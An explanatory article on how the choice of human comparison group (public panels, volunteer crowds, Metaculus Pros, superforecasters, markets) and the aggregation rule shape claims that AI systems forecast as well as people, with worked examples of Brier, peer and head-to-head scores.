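# Choosing the human comparison group for claims about AI forecasting skill

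## Why a forecasting claim needs a human comparison group

In July 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the best AI systems had become too close to the best human forecasters to tell apart clearly. Warren Hatch replied for Good Judgment Inc., the company that employs the forecasters known as superforecasters. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he objected that nobody had yet given both groups the same questions at the same time under the same rules.

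Forecasting here means putting a probability on a precisely worded question that later events will settle, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a research process and has it return a probability. A person's answer to the same question is also a probability, so both can be scored with the same formula. Judging whether the AI system's score is good requires a human baseline, meaning a group of people to compare it with and a rule for combining their answers.

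### The Brier score and its missing scale

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all her questions, and lower is better. Suppose she gives 70% to an event that happens, 20% to one that does not, and 90% to another that does not. Her penalties are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, and her average is 0.31. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so one confident mistake has left her behind a coin.

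A score of 0 is perfect, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, but a score depends as much on the questions as on the forecaster. Suppose there are two sets of ten questions. In the easy set, each event has a 10% chance of happening, and one happens. In the hard set, each has a 40% chance, and four happen. A strong forecaster gives exactly those probabilities. A weak one answers 25% to every question in the easy set and 60% to every question in the hard set.

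| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Strong forecaster | 0.090 | 0.240 |
| Weak forecaster | 0.113 | 0.280 |

The strong forecaster scores better on both sets. But if the weak one answers only the easy set and the strong one only the hard set, their published scores are 0.113 and 0.240, and the weak forecaster appears twice as good.

The reason shows up when the expected score splits into its parts. If p is the true chance of the event, the Brier score to expect from a forecast f is

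p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is the forecaster's error. The first term depends only on the question, so skill can't reduce it. We could subtract it if we knew p, but nobody knows p for real events. Metaculus, an online platform that scores the public's forecasts, gives the example of an oracle that advertises a Brier score of 0.085. Even an ideal forecaster, who knew every true probability, could expect that score only on questions with true chances of about 9% or 91%, so the advertised score is mostly evidence that the oracle answered easy questions.

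Changing the scoring scale does not remove the need for a human comparison group. In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the AI forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, switched to a "Brier Index" on which a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50% and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. The new numbers are easier to read, but a hard set of questions still lowers everyone's score. The conversion also leaves every ranking unchanged, as Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

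A forecaster's absolute score depends on the questions as well as on skill, as Metaculus found in its tournaments for AI bots. Its baseline score gives 0 to a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 to a perfect one. The best bot team's baseline score fell from 62 in the third quarter of 2024, when the team had nine bots, to 29 in the fourth, when it had one. Metaculus attributed the fall to its deliberate choice of more uncertain questions. Over the same two quarters, the bots' score against a team of professional human forecasters, on questions both teams had answered, hardly changed and if anything improved, going from −11.3 to −8.9, where 0 means equal accuracy.

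### Relative scores

Metaculus builds its relative scores on the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting what she really believes. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of moving from 99% to 99.9%, which raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong.

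The peer score compares one forecaster with everybody else on the same question:

Peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ [ln(p) − ln(pᵢ)]

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, N is the number of other forecasters, and pᵢ is the probability the i-th of them gave to that outcome. If three people give 60%, 80% and 90% to an event that then happens, their peer scores are about −34.7, +8.5 and +26.2. The peer scores on any question add up to zero, because each person's gain over another is the other's loss. A hard question lowers everyone's logarithmic score, and the subtraction removes most of that effect.

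A peer score of zero therefore means average accuracy among the participants, so a forecaster's score depends on who else takes part. The Community Prediction, Metaculus's published aggregate of its users' forecasts, has an average peer score of 12.9 on the main site. Metaculus regards that as very good, and the aggregate has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. A score of 12.9 in a tournament of bots would measure accuracy relative to those bots and would give no direct information about how the forecaster compares with people.

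For two parties there is the head-to-head score:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p_A / p_B)

Again, each p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A and B may be single forecasters or teams with one combined forecast each, and a score of zero means they did equally well. In late 2024 the leading bot gave a 12% probability of "yes" on a question comparing temperatures in Miami and Anchorage, and the professionals gave 86%. The answer was yes, so the bot scored −196.9. On a question about drought in Alabama, the bot gave a 37% probability of "yes" and the professionals gave 91%. The answer was no, so the formula uses the probabilities of "no", 63% and 9%, and the bot scored 194.6.

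Scores on single questions vary so widely that only averages over many questions are informative. The bot's average that quarter was −8.9. Metaculus illustrates a gap of that size with a hypothetical series of events that each have a true chance of 50%. If a perfect forecaster predicts 50% every time and a rival randomly predicts 30% or 70%, the rival averages roughly −9.

An AI and a human group can be compared directly only if they answered the same questions. Otherwise, someone has to estimate how hard each set of questions was, and the comparison depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

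### Who the humans are

To interpret a score measured relative to human forecasters, readers need to know how skilled those forecasters were rather than how hard the questions were. The comparison groups in use differ considerably in how they form and why their members take part.

Researchers who want a general-public panel recruit ordinary people through survey services. Members need no forecasting record and take part because they are paid. Such a panel is the closest available to a sample of the general public, though it includes only people who answer paid surveys.

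**Volunteer crowds** are people who chose to join a platform or tournament and who choose which questions to answer. Metaculus' *FAQ* mentions altruism, enjoyment and the chance to build a track record as attractions, and tournaments add medals and cash. A forecaster's share of the prize money grows with the square of her summed peer scores. Metaculus uses this rule to reward people for answering every question and answering early, but many do not. The crowd includes devoted hobbyists and people who answered one question and left.

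Metaculus pays its **Pro Forecasters**, whom it picks for their long records on its platform and their history of explaining their reasoning clearly. For its comparisons with bots, it has used teams of ten on about a hundred questions per tournament. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros had two days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

The term **superforecasters** refers to people selected for top accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme, or later by Good Judgment Inc., which holds the trademark and sells forecasting. The company now considers only candidates who have answered at least 100 questions on its public site. Alexander described Metaculus's Pros as "top professional superforecasters", but Hatch insists that they are not superforecasters, however good they may be, because superforecasting is a team process with its own training.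 The dispute is partly about a brand, but the distinction also matters because a result against one group may not carry over to the other.

**Market traders** choose to take part rather than being recruited. On a prediction market, they use real or virtual currency to buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and they buy when they think the price implies too low a probability. In real-money markets they trade for profit, and the price combines their judgments. This baseline is the least clearly human, because AIs can trade too. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the exchange Kalshi, and that other people's AIs were now competing with it for the remaining easy money.

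### Five different claims

"AI forecasts better than humans" can mean that a system is better than a typical person, a typical active forecaster, the best individual forecaster, a team of the best forecasters, or a market. People easily mix up these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

To show that a system forecasts better than a typical person, a researcher needs to compare it with a panel from the general public. Users of a forecasting platform are unsuitable because they chose to join, so they are more interested in forecasting than most people and perhaps more talented at it.

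Most tournament rankings support the claim that a bot is better than a typical active forecaster. In the annual forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the highest bot came 9th of 2,975 mostly human entrants (*Open Thread 419*). That is an impressive result, but a rank can overstate skill. Wilson and Bash, of Metaculus, entered a simple bot in the site's quarterly cup in early 2025, and it finished 25th of 617, inside the top 5%. Cup rankings add up peer scores and count a skipped question as zero, so an entrant who answered only one question had little chance of finishing high, however good she was. Wilson and Bash warn against treating the bot as the equal of a 95th-percentile human on any given question. On 27 questions from the same cup, the combined forecast of all the participants beat a team of the best bots by 4.8 points. The sample was small, but it shows how the same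 competition can support both "top 5% of humans" and "worse than the human crowd".

A comparison with the best individual human depends heavily on whether that person is chosen before or after the results are known. The top of a leaderboard is chosen afterwards, and partly reflects luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with the company behind one of the leading bots. Metaculus chooses its Pros in advance, which makes them a harder test. In its spring 2026 tournament, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the 99 questions they shared.

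Yet in that same tournament the two teams were almost level. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one forecast and the ten Pros into another, and the bots' head-to-head score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Quoting only the individual ranking would therefore suggest a much more lopsided result than quoting only the team score. Metaculus warns against reading its result as a tie, because there were too few questions to establish that the true difference is zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also rests on a failure to find a significant difference. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts behind that report date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone.

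Matching or beating elite forecasters does not show how a system would do against a market. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price on some questions. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of those questions published after the July report, found that no entry beat the price it was given, after correction for the 527 tests involved. The superforecasters' combined forecast did not beat the price either. An AI system could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions without improving on a price that anyone could look up.

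These distinctions partly explain why the argument continued after July. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Twelve days later, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pro team had again finished ahead of the bot team, by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points, and that four of the ten Pros had beaten every bot. The top humans are individual entrants in the Cup, a 2024 panel of superforecasters on ForecastBench, and ten hand-picked professionals in Wilson's comparison.

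## How elite forecasters are selected

The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to recruit forecasters, collect their probabilities and combine them as accurately as possible. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012 or whether North Korea would test a nuclear device early that year. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, from the University of Pennsylvania. According to the Luckbox magazine article *The Superforecasters*, it won after two years, and IARPA stopped funding the others.

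### The volunteers and the top 2%

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people began the first year. The volunteers were 83% male, their average age was 36, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 at the end of the year, regardless of accuracy.

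They also did well on reasoning tests. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 of them. They averaged 8.56 on a 12-item test of pattern puzzles, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. They averaged 2.10 on three questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer, almost the same as students at MIT.

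The project picked its elite forecasters from this pool by ranking people within their experimental groups at the end of the year. It had randomly assigned the volunteers to twelve groups, which differed in training and in whether people worked alone, saw the crowd's forecasts, joined a team or traded on a prediction market. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports that candidates had to answer at least 45 questions and score in the top 2% of their group. If a candidate declined, the invitation went to the next most accurate person. A skipped question counted as an average score, so nobody could reach the top by answering only a few easy questions.

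In the first round, the project selected 60 superforecasters out of 2,246 participants (about 2.7%), taking five from each experimental group. It placed them in five teams of twelve. Because the project ranked participants within each group, an untrained volunteer working alone did not have to outperform trained teams to be selected. The project repeated the selection every year.

### Regression to the mean

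Before the results came in, the Good Judgment Project asked other experts whether selecting elite forecasters would work, and the experts disagreed with each other. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) quotes one pessimist: "Expect nothing. Your lucky 'supers' will soon regress toward the mean."

The pessimist had a good statistical reason. A forecaster's score for a year is part skill and part luck, and people at the top of a ranking have usually had more than their share of both. The skill carries over to the next year, but the luck doesn't. How far the group should fall depends on the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between people that comes from lasting differences in skill:

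Expected later advantage = reliability × earlier advantage

If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% of forecasters will average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. If reliability is 0.5, their expected lead the next year is 0.5 × 2.42 = 1.21 standard deviations, which is still well above average. Their lead shrinks even though their skill hasn't changed, because half of the original lead was luck.

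If reliability were zero, the whole lead would disappear. Bowen (2022), in *Bayesian ranking and selection with applications to field studies, economic mobility, and forecasting*, points out that if everyone were about equally talented, 98% of the people the project's method identified as superforecasters would not really belong in the top 2%.

The project's scores were much more reliable than that, though estimates vary with the method. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports an internal consistency of 0.88, which measures how well a person's accuracy on some questions agrees with her accuracy on others. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) cites a lower correlation of 0.65 between all forecasters' performance in one year and the next, taken from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*.

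| Reliability | Expected later advantage of the top 2%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 (all luck) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0.65 (year-to-year correlation) | 1.57 |
| 0.88 (internal consistency) | 2.13 |
| 1 (all skill) | 2.42 |

Ordinary participants did regress toward the mean. Mellers, Stone and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when each person had answered about 15, and tracked them over the remaining questions. On those later questions, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.54, or about 1.9 standard deviations (the standard deviation of forecasters' average scores was 0.29). If scores were normally distributed, the top and bottom 100 of 743 people would have started about 3.2 standard deviations apart. By this rough estimate, nearly 60% of the early gap lasted, which is a large share for a record of about 15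 questions.

Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that superforecasters as a group defied regression to the mean two years in a row, staying highly accurate across hundreds of questions and many topics. But Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock's book, reports that only about 70% of individual superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

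Both results are better than skill alone should have produced. If scores are normally distributed and have a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% should be in the top 2% again a year later. A group can avoid regression entirely only if its scores contained no luck or if something else improved its later scores. The project had put the winners in teams with one another, which could have improved theirs.

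### What training and teams add

The project assigned some of these influences at random, so it could measure their effects. Training was a probability module of about 45 minutes that taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and argued about their reasoning on a website, but each entered their own forecast.

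Both helped. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when in a question's life people made their forecasts. The tournament used the original form of the score, which adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no". It runs from 0 to 2, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
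| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Midway through a question's life, training and teamwork together improved the average score from 0.39 to 0.28, and superforecasters did better by another 0.09. Forecasters chose their own questions, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the questions were. But the effects of training and teams also appeared when the researchers standardized scores within each question.

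Across the two years, accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with teamwork, 0.22 with intelligence, 0.22 with political knowledge and 0.17 with training. Being put on a team therefore mattered at least as much as intelligence in this pool, though nearly everyone in it was intelligent. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the tournament's four years. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reported that teams also outperformed individuals in all four years.

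The project did not assign people to elite teams at random, so the superforecasters' extra lead reflects both the selection of skilled people and the effect of working on an elite team. Horowitz and colleagues separated the two by comparing people who just earned an invitation with people who just missed one. The two groups had almost the same first-year scores and were presumably about equally skilled, so if the invited group did clearly better the next year, the invitation was probably the reason. The researchers included people who declined in the invited group, because those who accepted may have been more motivated.

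An invitation improved accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations of scores on single questions, with a standard error of 0.035. Forecasters' averages over many questions vary much less. Their standard deviation, mentioned above, is 0.29 in the same units, so the improvement equals about 0.9 standard deviations of those averages.

This is enough to explain why the superforecasters seemed not to regress. With a correlation of 0.65, their lead should have shrunk from 2.42 to 1.57. Adding 0.9 for the elite team brings it back to about 2.5. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples and the 0.9 applies only to people near the cut-off. Still, it suggests that the superforecasters' luck partly faded at about the same time as their working environment improved. The 2015 paper on superforecasters similarly describes them as "partly discovered and partly created".

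It is less clear which part of the elite environment improved performance. Everyone on an elite team received training, while some people just below the cut-off did not. Members also had talented colleagues and the flattering label "super". Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how well the same people would have done without the label, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

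Superforecasters were certainly more motivated than members of regular teams. They answered 95 questions on average, against 61, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* adds that they were more likely to share news and ask their teammates questions. Frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy in the project, but forecasters chose how often to update, so this does not prove that making an unmotivated forecaster update more often would help her as much.

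The tournament's scoring rule directly rewarded updating, because it scored forecasters for every day a question was open and carried their last forecast forward. If an event happens on day 30, someone who said 60% on the first day and never updated scores 0.32, while someone who moved from 60% to 85% halfway through gets a better score of 0.18. A study that asks for one forecast on one day removes this advantage. It would not remove the superforecasters' whole lead, because they were already well ahead in the first week, at 0.25 against 0.40 for trained teams.

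Good Judgment objects to a baseline of superforecasters who worked largely alone, citing the project's randomized trials. Those trials show that teams beat individuals, but they compared ordinary forecasters, so the best evidence about elite forecasters is the comparison near the cut-off.

### How Metaculus and RAND choose their professionals

Metaculus chooses its Pro Forecasters from a different pool and by a less explicit rule. Its public page on the Pros mentions the platform's more than 11,000 resolved questions (those with known answers) but gives no minimum score or minimum number of forecasts. More detail emerged in July 2026 from its argument with Hatch, whose essay, by Metaculus's account, had described the Pros as "whoever ran hottest last quarter".

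Metaculus replied that it chooses Pros for their records over several years. Every Pro had forecast at least 176 questions that had since resolved, and the median Pro had forecast more than 900. Metaculus estimated that every current Pro had ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform, and that the median Pro was close to the top 0.02%.

If the charge were true it would be serious, because a short record contains more luck. Suppose that scores from one quarter with 50 questions have a reliability of 0.5. A record *k* times as long has a reliability of

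*k* × 0.5 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.5)

if skill stays constant and the questions are equally informative. That gives 0.78 for 176 questions and 0.95 for 900. The top 2% on a single quarter would keep 1.21 standard deviations of their 2.42 lead, while the top 2% on a 900-question record would keep 2.29. Records as long as the median Pro's would therefore leave little room for luck.

The reply answers the charge, but the figures of 176 and 900 only describe the people Metaculus chose, and it has not published the rule it used to choose them. It also didn't say what period the rankings cover, which matters because a forecaster's best rank ever depends much more on luck than an average rank over several years. Metaculus also compared its 176 questions with Good Judgment's threshold of 100. These numbers don't show which group has more experience, because 176 is the shortest record among people already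 chosen and 100 is a condition of entry.

The names for elite forecasters add to the confusion. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) originally used the term "superforecasters" for its human comparison group, who had strong records on Metaculus. Its author changed the term to "expert forecasters" after learning that the original was a trademark, but the people and their scores stayed the same.

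The research organisation RAND also has a group called Pro Forecasters, which it selects for effort as well as accuracy. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* describes its 2025 group as the most accurate and engaged forecasters on its platform, plus a few with proven records on similar sites. They receive $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of work, must update their forecasts at least every two weeks, and may have to take on questions that others have neglected. Choosing engaged people is sensible, since updating was closely associated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. But RAND gives no threshold for accuracy or engagement, so an outsider can't tell how the group compares with the superforecasters or the Metaculus Pros.

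All three organisations need people to build up a record first, which takes time. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, say that an organiser with enough resources should start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then select the top 2%. For organisers who cannot wait that long, *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) proposes short tests that adjust to each person's answers and predict forecasting skill. These tests could help recruit a promising panel, but a comparison with AI would still need the panel's actual forecasts.

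### Who is missing from an elite panel

Forecasting tournaments can select only from the people who enter, however good their selection method is. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites an estimate that about 1.5% of 14,300 participants in more than a decade of Good Judgment research became superforecasters, and notes that the participants had selected themselves. Superforecasters are therefore the best of a group of educated, mostly male enthusiasts. They probably rank far above the top 2% cutoff for the general population, but equally talented people may never have heard of forecasting tournaments.

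Dropout narrows the group further, although it was only 7% in the Good Judgment Project's first season and 3% in its second. The analysis that found consistent skill covered only 743 of the 1,593 people who began the first year outside the prediction markets. These 743 took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. People who persist may be more consistent than those who leave.

Dropout can make a small tournament useless for selecting elite forecasters. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two rounds of COVID-19 forecasting by public health practitioners in England. Seventeen people entered the first round, nine of them returned for the second, and their results in the two rounds had little correlation. With only nine people, this is weak evidence against lasting skill, but it does show that a tournament of this size cannot identify an elite.

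A study of elite forecasters also selects for those who accept its invitation. The 39 superforecasters whom ForecastBench recruited in 2024 had to be free for a nine-day study. The busiest, who could be those whose forecasts are most in demand, may have declined. Alternatively, the keenest may have accepted, which would make the panel look better than the average superforecaster. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, so it matters how many people a study invited and how many agreed.

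Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting political and economic questions that stayed open for an average of about 109 days. Within that range, people who did well on one region, question format or time span tended to do well on the others, and Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation.

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* mentions that practised forecasters on Metaculus, who were not specialists, appear to have beaten experts in infectious-disease modelling on several questions about the pandemic. But forecasters labelled as elite do not always do best in a new tournament. The organisers of CSET Foretell, a tournament run by a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, had a designated team of "top forecasters". According to *Comparing top forecasters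 and domain experts*, another team had a relative Brier score four times better than that team's.

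## How combining individual forecasts changes the human score

Researchers can score each panel member's forecasts and average the results, which measures how well a typical member did. They can instead combine the members' forecasts into one probability and score that, which measures how well the group did. The combined forecast usually scores better, by an amount that depends on the rule used to combine them.

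Suppose three people forecast an event at 60%, 70% and 95%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025, which average 0.084. The mean of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. The group scores better than its typical member, even though none of the individual forecasts changed.

### Why the mean beats the average forecaster

This improvement is a matter of algebra. Call the forecasts f₁ to f_N, their mean m, and the outcome o. Each person's error has two parts:

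fᵢ − o = (fᵢ − m) + (m − o)

Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives the average of each squared part, plus a cross term, 2(m − o) times the average of (fᵢ − m). The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. That leaves

(1/N) Σ (fᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − m)²

or, rearranged,

Brier score of the mean = average individual Brier score − variance of the forecasts

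In the example the variance is 0.0217, and 0.0842 − 0.0217 = 0.0625.

A variance can't be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual forecasters' scores, whatever the outcome. It can still score worse than the best forecaster, as it did here compared with the person who said 95%.

The identity doesn't show that a more diverse crowd is more accurate, though it is often read that way. Changing a forecast changes the average individual score as well as the variance. If the person who said 60% had said 30%, the variance would have risen from 0.022 to 0.072, but the average individual score would have worsened from 0.084 to 0.194, and the score of the mean would have nearly doubled, to 0.1225. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, repeats this objection from earlier critics and cites forecasting data in which crowds that disagreed more also had larger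 errors.

### Median, mean and mean of log-odds

The median is the middle forecast, so one extreme answer has little effect on it. Another common rule averages the forecasts' log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The rule takes the mean,

L = (1/N) Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

and converts it back to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The three forecasts have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 19. Their log-odds average 1.40, which converts to a probability of 80.2%. This rule gives more influence to confident forecasts than the mean does, because moving from 95% to 99% changes the log-odds much more than moving from 50% to 54%.

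| | Combined forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the individual scores | none | 0.084 | 0.584 |
| Median | 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Mean | 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| Mean of log-odds | 80.2% | 0.039 | 0.643 |

The ranking of the three rules reverses depending on whether the event happens. The median scores worse than the average individual if it does, and the mean of log-odds scores worse if it doesn't. The algebraic guarantee covers only the mean. The rule with the best expected score is the one whose answer is closest to the event's true chance. In this example, that is the median if the true chance is below 72.5%, the mean of log-odds if it is above about 77.6%, and the mean in between. Nobody knows the true chance, so only results from many questions can show which rule works best for a particular crowd.

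Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tried several rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives the Brier scores.

| | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Mean of log-odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

The best score is about 20% lower than the worst, even though the questions and the crowd are the same. Whether an AI system that scored 0.120 on these questions would have beaten this crowd depends on the rule used to combine the forecasts.

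The mean of log-odds is not always the most accurate way to combine forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, combined the first thirty eligible forecasts on questions from the Good Judgment Project, and the median generally beat the mean, which is more sensitive to outliers. Douven found that the mean beat the median with AI models. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, the mean of ten cloud-hosted models scored 0.312, the median 0.343 and the mean of log-odds 0.360 (lower is better). The models could not search the internet. All three scores are worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time, so the models must often have been confidently wrong. The mean probably did best because it stayed closest to 50%.

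### Extremizing

Combined forecasts of real events are often too cautious. Extremizing corrects this by moving them away from 50%, usually by multiplying the mean log-odds by a factor a greater than 1:

Extremized forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−aL))

With a = 1.5, the 80.2% in the example becomes 89.1%. This improves the Brier score from 0.039 to 0.012 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.643 to 0.793 if it doesn't.

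*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) traces the excess caution to two causes. The first is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. A forecaster who ought to say 95% can be at most 5 points too high but as many as 95 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. This does not affect the median or, arguably, the mean of log-odds. The second cause, which affects all three rules, is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is sensibly cautious as a result. The group knows more than any member, so the combined forecast is more cautious than it should be.

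In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate the second cause with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips land heads. Each expert should put the chance of heads at 2/3, so every averaging rule also gives 2/3. But someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4. Moving from 2/3 to 3/4 takes an extremizing factor of about 1.6. If both experts had seen the same flip, 2/3 would already be right and extremizing would make it worse.

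How much to extremize therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to test a method that extremizes more as the crowd grows. It was the most successful of the statistical rules that need no past data. But when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team, it did worse than a plain average of probits, which are similar to log-odds. Teammates had already pooled much of their evidence by talking, so an extremizing factor that suits strangers on a website could be too large for a team of professionals who discuss each question.

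Extremizing has a good record in tests. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) applied a one-factor formula of this kind to forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The formula beat several widely used rules for combining forecasts. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a blog post that discusses the paper, the factor with the best Brier score lay somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921. Across that range, the combined forecast in the three-person example would vary from 84% to 99.6%.

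Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected each person's forecasts before averaging their log-odds. This method improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the questions.

### Weighting by recency and past accuracy

On a question that stays open for months, some forecasts are out of date. An organiser can give each forecast a weight wᵢ that is larger for newer ones and use the weighted mean of the log-odds:

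L = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used a simpler method, dropping the older forecasts and averaging the rest. Metaculus uses a recency-weighted median for its Community Prediction. A weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast to the highest, reach half their total. If the 60%, 70% and 95% forecasts have weights of 1, 2 and 4, the weighted median is 95%, because the newest forecast has more than half the total weight.

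On Sevilla's questions, favoring recent forecasts improved the score of the mean of log-odds from 0.130 to 0.116, while extremizing alone improved it only to 0.126. Favoring recent forecasts helps only when people answer at different times, so a panel that answers on a single day gains nothing from it. An AI system that forecasts once, when a question opens, is also at a disadvantage against a crowd that keeps updating until the question closes.

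Weights can also reflect track records. The formula in the 2022 study was

wᵢ ∝ (1 − Bᵢ)^α × uᵢ^β

Bᵢ is the forecaster's average Brier score on other questions, and uᵢ is how often she updated on this question compared with the most active forecaster. The exponents α and β, each between 0 and 1, set how much accuracy and updating affect the weight. The researchers assigned newcomers a score of 0.25. A forecaster with an excellent score of 0.10 therefore gets at most 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 times the weight of a newcomer who updated equally often.

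Until November 2024, Metaculus published an aggregate of this type, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a more elaborate model to weight and recalibrate users' forecasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, it scored 0.107 and the simpler Community Prediction scored 0.108.

Choosing forecasters by their records can help more. Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasters in the Good Judgment Project on a measure of accuracy that also rewarded participation, and found that scores in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with scores in the next. They then ranked the thirty forecasts on each question by the forecasters' past accuracy and kept only the top ten or twenty. This improved the combined forecast, more clearly for the mean than for the median, which outliers already affected little.

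### Rules that need past data

The mean, the median and the mean of log-odds need only the forecasts. Recency weighting doesn't need past results either if the organiser fixes the weights in advance. Accuracy weights need each person's track record, and a fitted extremizing factor needs earlier questions with known answers.

Fitting a rule to the same questions used to test it makes its score look better than it should. In the three-person example, someone who chose the extremizing factor after the event happened could pick a very large one and score almost 0. If the event hadn't happened, a factor of zero would turn the forecast into 50% and cut the score from 0.643 to 0.25. A single factor can't fit hundreds of questions this well, but a formula with a separate weight for every forecaster can fit chance patterns much more closely.

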